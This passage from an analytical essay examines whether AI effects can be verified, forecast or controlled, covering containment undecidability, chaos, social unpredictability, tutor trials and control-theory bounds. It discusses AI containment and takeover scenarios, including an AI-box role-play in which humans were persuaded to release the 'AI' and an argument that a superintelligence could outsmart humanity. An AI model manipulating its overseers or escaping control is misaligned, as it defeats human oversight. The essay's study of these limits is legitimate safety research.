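For instance, *T* might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. If the conjecture is true, *Harm* could not correctly declare this version of *HaltHarm* harmless without in effect settling the conjecture.

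Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program on any input and perform at least one harmful operation. They define containment as blocking the machine when it would harm people and allowing it to act otherwise. Containment therefore requires a working *Harm*, so they conclude that no program can contain a superintelligence.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with the complexity of the world. *HarmHumans* is harmful by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether the program will ever reach it, so a perfect world model would not help. The theorem therefore describes a different obstacle from Yudkowsky's and does not directly support his argument.

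The theorem is also not specific to superintelligence. An office computer with unlimited memory could simulate any program too, so nobody can write a perfect harm detector for it either. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. Higher stakes might make it unacceptable to run a superintelligence without one, but the theorem does not show that a superintelligence would be harder to check.

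Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result. It shows that a property is undecidable if it depends only on what a program computes and if some programs have it and others lack it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that containment may not depend only on what a program computes. A program might write a secret into its memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and give the same answer as a harmless program. Containment would then depend on how the program computes as well as on its answer, and Rice's theorem would not settle whether containment is decidable.

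Fox accepts that the original result follows if only outputs count, so the disagreement is largely about what "contained" means. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky, playing an AI in a text chat, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three of five trials. The trials are some evidence that people are poor guards, but they hardly bear on what a program can decide.

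Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to another undecidable problem, identifying "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. They noted in 2016 that, for about 40 tiny programs with five internal states, nobody had managed to prove that they ran forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger cases may be hopeless, but people found arguments that worked for these particular programs. A developer checking one AI system is also dealing with a particular program, though an enormously bigger one.

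### Programs built to be checked

The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but developers can restrict the kinds of programs they write. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, so that the design guarantees alignment. In a simpler case, a program without loops or other repetition always stops, so a checker can confirm that a program will stop by verifying that it contains no repetition.

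Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, works for restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because they say it would use a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They argue that a machine without this generality could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change, but they do not prove this. Using a general programming language does not by itself rule out proofs. The seL4 operating-system kernel is written in C, a general-purpose language, and has a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. But seL4 is tiny compared with a modern AI system, and nobody has shown that the method would scale that far.

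Another reply is that real machines are finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated one and will never stop. That makes its halting problem decidable, but with one kilobyte of memory the limit is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps. More practically, Melo and colleagues suggest requiring every AI system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. If *HaltHarm* had to stop within an hour, a checker could run it in a safe simulation for an hour and see whether it reached the harmful instruction.

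However, a time limit on the program does not limit its effects. The route app suggests Mill Street in less than a second, but the queue it causes lasts all morning. To predict the queue, the simulation would have to include the city, and its prediction would be only as accurate as its world model.

The most useful practical reply is that a checker does not have to approve everything harmless. *Harm* must correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, and Alfonseca and colleagues require the same of containment in their definition. A cautious checker can instead reject any program that it cannot prove safe. In their construction, it could reject every program that contains *HarmHumans*, even if the program would never reach it. This would block some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through.

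Such a checker may reject so much that nobody wants to use it. One way to reduce this problem is proof-carrying code, where whoever produces a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. The checker then only has to confirm the proof, so Christiano's point applies fully. AI systems that can write machine-checkable proofs may make this approach easier than it used to be, though a safety proof also needs a precise statement of what is safe.

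That requirement brings back the difficulty that the theorem left out. Showing a driver a detour could hurt someone, but unlike *HarmHumans*, it isn't labelled as harmful. A checker that only rejects operations on a list of harmful ones will approve an operation whose harm nobody has foreseen.

### Whether finite systems are any easier

A decidable problem is called intractable when the answer may take far too long to compute. Yao argues that verifying the safety of an AI system is intractable, using decision rules built from logical formulas. Each rule is safe only if its formula is true for every combination of its variables' values. One bad combination proves a rule unsafe, but for some formulas the only known way to prove a rule safe is, in effect, to try nearly all the combinations. With 60 true-or-false variables, that means about 10¹⁸ combinations, or 37 years at a billion per second.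 This kind of problem is called coNP-complete. Similarly, in software, it is easier to confirm a reported security hole than to show that there are none.

The result concerns the hardest formulas. Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to consider, because a capable AI system will search for rare situations and exploit them. That is a good reason not to rely on average performance, but a reviewer can still reject a decision rule that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler one. Yao's broader conclusion, that safety through machine learning is logically impossible, goes well beyond what this theorem shows.

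Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds to Melo and colleagues by arguing that restricting AI to finite machines does not solve the problem. The paper accepts that exhaustive search could verify one fixed, finite system, given enough time, but its impossibility result covers *all* finite systems at once. The result relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list every statement of a standard logical language that is true in all finite structures. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every safety property expressible in that language, whether the property holds on every possible finite configuration of hardware.

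Few developers need a universal certificate. They need to check only the systems they intend to run, on machines with finite memory, and that is a finite task. Melo and colleagues do not need one either, because they would prove each system safe as they built it.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even a single fixed system can be intractable to check. The theorem assumes that describing the system's self-modification requires a logic expressive enough to state every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If some of them have no fast solution, as is generally assumed, no checker can always be right, always give an answer and always be fast. Gumbau Mezquita says this applies only to the worst safety requirements. The author asserts that AGI would need the more expressive logic but does not derive this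 from any actual AI system. The paper also overstates the result once, by concluding that some requirements would take exponential time to check. The assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many running times lie between the two.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a limit on checking systems that rewrite themselves. If a rule for self-modification would turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, no procedure can tell in every case whether the next modification will preserve safety. This result is Rice's theorem applied to the effect of a modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

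That conclusion is too strong. A program that answers every question with 1 today, 2 tomorrow, and so on computes something different every day, yet a short proof shows that it will never give a negative answer. The same modification rule, harmless here, could ruin other programs. The theorem rules out a universal method for deciding which modifications are safe, but it allows proofs about particular modifications, and a gate that refuses any modification without such a proof. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that limiting a system to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though it also limits how much the system can improve itself.

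The same gap affects two further arguments in the paper. The first is that any checker that finishes can examine only a limited range of behaviour, so a system can always misbehave outside that range. This holds for tests but not for proofs. For example, *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n* because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, and this proof covers infinitely many cases without trying them. The second argument is that only an AGI could supervise an AGI, so every supervisor would need another supervisor. But when the supervised system can supply a proof, a small program can check it, even if that program could never have found the proof itself.

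A proof of this kind covers only the property that someone wrote down. The route app's developers could prove that it will never send a driver down a closed road, whatever the request, and the proof still would not rule out the Mill Street detour.

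## How far ahead effects can be forecast

When people can't check an effect by examining the output, they have to forecast it. For the Mill Street detour, a forecaster would start with the app's data at 8:10, such as where the cars are and how many drivers usually follow its advice, and predict the traffic on the street at 8:30. Some of that data is always wrong, and how long the forecast stays useful depends largely on whether the errors shrink or grow over time.

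Errors about the starting temperature of a heated room shrink over time. Suppose the heater runs at a fixed power and two people disagree by 4 degrees about the room's present temperature. They should still forecast the same temperature for tomorrow, because the room settles at a level that depends on the heater and the cold outside, whatever temperature it started from. An error in the outdoor forecast would matter more. In other systems, the starting state matters a great deal.

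### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow roughly exponentially. This can happen even if the system follows exact rules with no randomness.

Let *δ* be the error in the starting information and *λ* the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is *δe*^(*λt*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting *δe*^(*λT*) equal to *Δ* and solving for *T* gives

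*T* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

If *Δ* is the error of a guess based on long-run averages, *T* is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than that guess. The formula is approximate because errors grow more slowly once they become large.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day, that the starting error is 0.1 degrees, and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches 3.2 degrees. The error can grow 32-fold, which is five doublings, so the forecast is useful for five days. Each extra day requires halving the starting error, so ten extra days would require a starting error 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller, or about 0.0001 degrees.

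Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of a disk. Forecasting 24 bounces would require knowing the starting position to within about a 244-millionth of an atom's width.

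The formula assumes that small and large errors grow at the same rate, in which case better measurements can always extend the forecast a little. But in a system with motion on many scales, such as the atmosphere, small errors may grow faster than large ones. If the first halving of the starting error adds a day to the forecast, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, then all the halvings together can never add more than two days, however good the instruments become. Some meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it would put a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

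### Whether AI has moved the weather horizon

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this estimate to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early simulation of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. More detailed simulations have since given slightly longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes.

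Vonich and Hakim investigated whether any starting state would have given a good forecast for longer. They ran Google DeepMind's AI weather system GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they calculated which small changes to the starting state would have brought the forecast closer to the weather that followed, made those changes and ran the forecast again, repeating this many times. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of the cases, they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful by a standard test for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

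This method cannot forecast next month's weather, because it needs that weather as an input. It shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that finding them in real time remains unsolved. Some of the adjustments to the starting states also seem to cancel GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another AI system, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

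AI weather systems also seem to lack the butterfly effect, in that their smallest errors do not grow especially fast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained AI systems on data from a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In an AI system trained only on the slow variables, recorded at wide intervals, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the toy system itself, and it forecast those variables much better than an AI system trained on the full data.

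A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors have little influence on large weather patterns. If so, the atmosphere itself would be predictable a month ahead. Slow error growth inside an AI system may not be evidence for this, because in the toy system the AI's errors grew more slowly than those of the system it was imitating. That result doesn't settle the question for the real atmosphere. Neither study produced a real-time forecast that was useful beyond two weeks.

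### Processes with no shortcut

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody knows the starting state exactly, but some processes may be hard to forecast even with perfect information. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,500 almost immediately. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes have no such formula, so working out their state after a million steps takes about a million steps of computation. He called this computational irreducibility. His main examples were cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change according to a fixed rule based on neighbouring cells.

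In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single idealised particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional force field can imitate any computer program. The halting problem then applies to the particle, so no procedure can answer every question about its long-term motion, even if its starting state is known exactly. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) extends the point to any physical system that can imitate a general computer. But such proofs rely on unlimited memory or perfect precision, which real systems lack, and they don't show that there is no shortcut for forecasting city traffic or the weather.

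Even an irreducible process can be predictable in practice. Irreducibility means that no shortcut can reduce the number of steps, but a fast computer can run those steps before a slow process does, as weather centres do every day. A process may also have a simple shortcut for its large-scale behaviour even if it has none for its details. Yampolskiy quotes Israeli and Goldenfeld, who showed this for some cellular automata by building simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale patterns without tracking the small-scale details.

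Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot forecast what a superintelligence will do. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This rules out predicting every decision, but a weak chess player can still predict some of a champion's moves, and can predict even more confidently that the champion will win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions remain possible. Being able to predict that an AI system will reach its goal does little to reassure its controller, though, because side effects depend on how the system gets there.

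### A child's school grades and a hit song

Many of the effects of AI outputs depend on people, and there is no agreed equation for how people behave. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict people's lives from very detailed records. Their Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study that had followed American children since their births around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, mostly collected between birth and age nine. Participants also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

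The organisers scored 160 teams using R², which is 0 for someone who always guesses the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average. A simple formula with four variables, three of them about the mother at the time of the birth, did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so a different technique would probably not have helped much.

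The challenge took place in 2017, and about two thousand families is a small training set for thirteen thousand variables, so the low scores don't prove that better prediction is impossible. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes of the errors. They divide prediction error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error comes from failing to find the best prediction that the recorded variables allow, and data on more families can reduce it. Irreducible error remains however many families are added, because children with identical records have different outcomes.

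One boy, called Charles in the study, had grades of 1.75 on a four-point scale, while the best algorithm had predicted 3.15. He attended school online and worked in the basement that term, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out and moved him back upstairs. A survey at age nine could not have recorded these events. Asking again at age 14 might have helped, so "irreducible" here means irreducible for a forecast made six years ahead with those particular questions.

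Lundberg and colleagues found important things the survey had missed in individual cases, but no short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much overall. This is some evidence that a better questionnaire would not have been enough, although 40 families is a small sample.

A different kind of limit appears when people influence each other. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab experiment, in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

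All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of audience, yet different songs became hits in each. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who could not see the download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing more about the songs or the audience could not have removed this uncertainty, since both were essentially the same in every world. The worlds differed in who happened to arrive first and what those people downloaded.

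The songs' success became even less predictable in a second version of the experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. So a designer can reduce how far ahead social effects can be forecast just by making other people's choices more prominent. Design changes may also make effects easier to forecast. For example, traffic might be more predictable if a route app didn't send everyone to the street that looked fastest a minute ago.

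### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 show how much the effect of an AI output can depend on where people use it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the first, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini as a tutor in some lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons and students worked in pairs. Test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more.

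*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in daily remedial mathematics sessions practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They made small gains, but the tutor added nothing to the gains from Khan Academy practice alone, according to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026).

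*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland, where the provost wanted evidence before giving an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. The researcher Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Liu found that the assistant undermined students' engagement and hurt their grades.

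The trials differed in the students' ages, the subjects and the products, so they cannot show which difference mattered. But the first two tutors produced similar kinds of output. The developers of the trial version of Khanmigo had set it to coach students instead of giving answers, and in Sierra Leone only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. In Sierra Leone 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms used it for at least 12 hours, a much larger share than Google's team had expected, but students in Tennessee seldom used Khanmigo. Someone who had read every message in advance would still have needed to predict whether students would use the tutor.

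The university in Maryland did not have to make that prediction because it first tried the assistant on a small scale. Such a trial replaces a long forecast with a measurement, as feedback control does more generally.

### Averages and risks

Forecasts of averages can remain useful long after forecasts of the exact course of events have failed. Past records give a good idea of how many days will be wet in Milan next June, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon. Suppose Mill Street jams on 10% of school mornings, independently of each other. Over 200 school mornings, the city can expect about 20 jams, and the number will be between 12 and 28 in about 95% of years. That is enough information to decide whether to close the street to through traffic, even though the city can't predict which mornings will be bad.

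This works only if the future resembles the past and the mornings are independent. A change to the app could make every morning worse at once, and the old records would then be misleading. Rare events are even harder to forecast, because a disaster that happens once in a thousand years will probably not appear in 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather systems, though accurate, struggle with extremes that have no precedent in their training data. The worst effects of a new AI system are also likely to have no precedent in the data.

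AI systems have become good at estimating risks. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares the ten best AI bots in its tournament with ten professional forecasters on questions such as whether an event will happen by a certain date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

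*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which covers another comparison, similarly reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by July 2026. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so that comparison relies on extrapolation.

These results show that the best AI forecasters have improved very quickly and are about as good as the best people. A tie with professionals doesn't show how much further AI could improve. The bots may soon pull well ahead, or most of the remaining uncertainty may be in the world itself, in which case greater intelligence would improve forecasts only a little.

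### The limits on the AI system's own forecasts

If the environment makes an AI system's effects hard to forecast, the system itself will also have trouble forecasting them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument. It considers a superintelligence whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics prevents even this superintelligence from measuring positions and speeds with perfect precision. In a chaotic system, uncertainty on the scale of atoms can quickly grow large enough to see, as it does after 12 bounces in pinball.

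Chaos may also make people partly unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic processes at every scale from molecules to societies. It rejects the strong claim that human behaviour is inherently unpredictable in the long run, because some behaviour can clearly be predicted well in advance. A superintelligence might therefore be able to forecast that most people in a city will go to work on Monday, but not what a particular person will say at lunch.

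In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger concludes that chaos limits skill, since a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this doesn't follow, because the calculation concerns a ball bouncing with nobody playing and doesn't show where the limit is, even for human players. The objection seems right, because a player can see the ball coming back and hit it without having predicted its path. Heninger partly anticipates this by observing that players improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the game and practising where the ball is more predictable.

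A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence can do but argues that this would not stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over. Both sides would face the same chaos, so an AI system would only have to forecast and adapt better than people to defeat them.

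These replies are convincing about the AI system's goals, but they do not extend to its side effects. An AI system can choose a plan that will reach its goal whatever the weather does or whoever objects, so chaos gives people little protection against a hostile system. But the plan will also have other effects, and these depend on unpredictable parts of the environment even when the goal does not. Even an AI system that wanted to harm nobody could not foresee all the harm it might do, which limits how much it can promise.

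### Whether complexity rules out general intelligence

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. They say that engineering it would require a mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence, and that the model would have to be good enough to run on a computer. They describe this system, the brain and body in their surroundings, as complex, open to outside influences, and always changing in ways that no fixed set of equations can capture. They apply the argument to language in particular and conclude that machines will never master human conversation.

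By 2026 the evidence on conversation is against Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot handle complex systems. Students in the Sierra Leone trial exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini, almost all of them about the lesson, and learned more mathematics than their peers. AI systems also match professional forecasters on questions about politics and business, which are complex systems too. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these abilities are limited and do not add up to general intelligence, but their argument was meant to explain why machines could not handle such environments at all.

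Engineers do not always have to model a complex system before they can build something that works in it. GraphCast learned to forecast large weather patterns from decades of records, without being given equations for the atmosphere and without representing most of the details. An AI system may likewise produce useful outputs with a very incomplete model of the world, as people do.

Training works best when new situations resemble the training data, and complex systems keep producing situations that don't. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to fail in unfamiliar situations, sometimes seriously. Such failures make a system less reliable but don't prevent it from being capable, and a capable but unreliable system may be harder to control than one that can do little.

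### Catastrophes that nobody planned

An AI system that cannot forecast well enough to plan a catastrophe could still cause one. To plan a catastrophe, the system must find a course of action that leads there and recognise this in advance, but to cause one it only has to take such an action, for whatever reason.

In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio electricity company. The operators did not realise that their power lines were going out of service one after another, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The software had no goals and could not have predicted anything. Its failure caused so much damage because people relied on it and the grid was already in a state where local failures could spread.

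An AI system that acts very often also has more chances to cause a rare disaster. Suppose one output in a billion would set off a serious failure and an AI system produces ten million outputs a day. It would cause such a failure by chance about once every 100 days on average. The numbers are invented, but widely used systems operate on this scale, and a risk of one in a billion is far too small to find by testing a few thousand outputs.

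A system that wanted to cause harm would be more dangerous than an equally capable one that caused harm by accident, because it could search for the rare actions that do the most damage and try to stop people from repairing the damage. Most accidents stop well short of catastrophe because something in the environment limits their effects. An accident is most likely to become a catastrophe when nothing limits them, for example when they spread by themselves, as in a blackout or an epidemic, and people notice too late to contain them.

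## Correcting effects as they appear

A controller can correct an effect it did not predict if it detects the effect early enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. This is the main reply to the argument that unpredictable effects must be uncontrollable.

The reply works even for some chaotic systems, which nobody can forecast for long. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

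*x*(*n*+1) = *r* *x*(*n*)(1 − *x*(*n*)).

With *r* = 3.7825 the sequence is chaotic. A number that starts exactly at the fixed point, about 0.7356, stays there, but any small error grows about 1.8-fold per step, so an error of 0.0001 reaches 0.01 in eight steps. The controller waits until the number happens to fall between 0.725 and 0.745, then adjusts *r* in proportion to the number's distance from 0.7356. Adjustments of at most 2% shrink a small error to about 42% of its size at each step. In the simulation, control ran from step 50 to step 150. The number stayed near 0.7356 during that period and became erratic again as soon as control stopped.

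This controller never needs a forecast more than one step ahead, but it needs an accurate measurement at every step, a response that works, and a rule for how the number behaves near the target. Several theorems show what happens when responses, measurements or time are limited.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety. The law, which is proved by a counting argument, is that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces.

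Suppose an unheated room would end the night from 0 to 7 degrees below its target, in whole degrees, which makes eight possible disturbances. The heater has two settings, which add 0 or 4 degrees. Even someone who knows exactly how cold the night will be cannot always reach the target. The best plan is to leave the heater off when the unheated room would end the night 0 to 3 degrees short, and turn it on when it would end 4 to 7 degrees short. The room then ends the night 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees short, which leaves four possible outcomes.

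No other plan does better, because with eight nights and two settings, at least one setting has to be used on four or more nights, and those nights all end at different temperatures. In general, *R* possible responses to *D* disturbances leave at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. This heater would need eight settings to reach the same temperature every night.

The argument holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. Often they don't. A deep cellar may stay at the same temperature on all eight nights with no heater. A barrier across Mill Street keeps through traffic out whether the drivers came because of the app, a closed lane or a football match, so one response deals with many disturbances. Different outcomes may also be equally acceptable. If nobody minds a room that is three degrees too cool, two settings are enough.

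So a controller needs only enough responses to distinguish between the disturbances that would otherwise lead to unacceptable results, rather than one for every possible event in the world.

Chin and colleagues apply the law to loss of control over AI and treat variety as having several dimensions. A heater lacks variety if it is too weak for a blizzard or if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. In social settings, they add, designers may not know which disturbances to expect, and a range of responses that is adequate today may become inadequate as norms and beliefs change. That makes Ashby's count hard to do for a city, let alone for humanity, so the law is more useful as a warning than as a calculation.

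### How much a measurement can help

Ashby's example assumes that someone knows how cold the night will be. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such knowledge can contribute. They measure uncertainty about a system's state *X* by its entropy,

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of state *x*. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, and a state known for certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*C*) is the average amount by which knowing the controller's setting *C* reduces uncertainty about *X*. It is zero if the controller acts without looking. The theorem is

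Δ*H*_closed ≤ Δ*H*_open + *I*(*X*;*C*).

Here Δ*H*_closed is the entropy a controller removes in one step using feedback, and Δ*H*_open is the most it could remove without measuring. Each bit of information gained by measuring therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

If a switch is equally likely to be on or off, a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone achieves nothing without looking, because a flipped switch is still equally likely to be on or off. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit of information and can flip the switch only when it is on. The switch then always ends up off, which removes exactly one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the measurement yields only about 0.53 bits, and the switch still ends up on in 10% of cases.

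A stronger controller might not need the sensor. If it could push the switch to "off" from either position, it would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without measuring the switch's position. The bound limits only what measurement adds to control, not what force or good design can achieve without it.

The open-loop term needs a careful definition, as an example shows. A ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, so its entropy is 2 bits. One lever moves the ball to box 1 if it is in box 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Another lever moves the ball from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever without knowing where the ball is removes half a bit of entropy. A controller that first measures which pair of boxes holds the ball, which is one bit of information, can always get it into box 1 and so removes 2 bits. This is more than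 the 1.5 bits given by adding the one bit of information to the half bit removed without it. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper therefore defines Δ*H*_open as the largest reduction possible from *any* starting distribution. That is 1 bit in this example, so the bound is 2 bits, which equals the reduction the controller achieves.

Low entropy also does not guarantee good control. A room that is certain to be at 45 degrees has zero entropy, even if that is the wrong temperature. Touchette and Lloyd therefore treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

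The theorem covers a single step, but anyone supervising an AI system would have to act repeatedly. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls the version for many steps "very weak". That version ignores the connections between earlier measurements and later actions, so it shows only that some strategy obeys the bound, and other strategies may exceed it. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that repeated measurements overlap, and only new information reduces entropy further. For example, a second thermometer reading taken one second after the first adds little. Cao and Feito list the general limits on repeated feedback as an open problem.

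Bania also proves that feedback cannot beat the best fixed plan, on average, unless the controller's actions carry some information about the system. Sometimes the controller has to act to get that information. In one of Bania's examples, a variable starts at 1 and should be 0 after two moves, but the controller doesn't know whether the control works forwards or backwards, as with an unmarked shower tap. Any first move, however small, reveals the direction and lets the second correct the error exactly, while waiting reveals nothing. With an AI system, such an experiment is safe only if a small move in the wrong direction does little harm.

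### Keeping up with a growing error

Some errors grow unless someone corrects them, and the controller then needs information at a minimum rate. Let *x* be a variable's distance from its target and *u* the correction, with

*x*(*t*+1) = 4*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*).

Suppose the controller can only place *x* within an interval of width 1. One step later the interval is 4 wide. The correction can shift the interval towards zero, but only a measurement can narrow it. A one-bit measurement shows at most which half contains *x*, which reduces the width from 4 to 2. The uncertainty therefore doubles at each step, even though the controller makes the best use of every bit. With 2 bits per step the width stays at 1, so the controller needs more than 2 bits per step to bring *x* to its target.

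| Different messages per step | Bits per step | Width of the interval after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.001 |

This is a case of the data-rate theorem. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that when random disturbances also occur at every step, the minimum number of different messages is the whole-number part of the growth factor plus one. A growth factor of 4 therefore requires five messages.

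*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) gives the minimum rate for a linear system whose parts grow at different rates. It is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors, counting only the parts that grow. A system with one part that quadruples and another that doubles requires more than 3 bits per step. A part in which errors die out by themselves requires none, which is why a thermostat can control a room with so little information.

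In these examples the controller knows the growth factor exactly. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2014) studies controllers that know it only roughly. This poorer world model requires better measurements. If the factor could be anything from 3.65 to 4.35, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 2.30 bits per step, compared with 2.12 bits when the factor is known to be 4.35, the worst value in the range.

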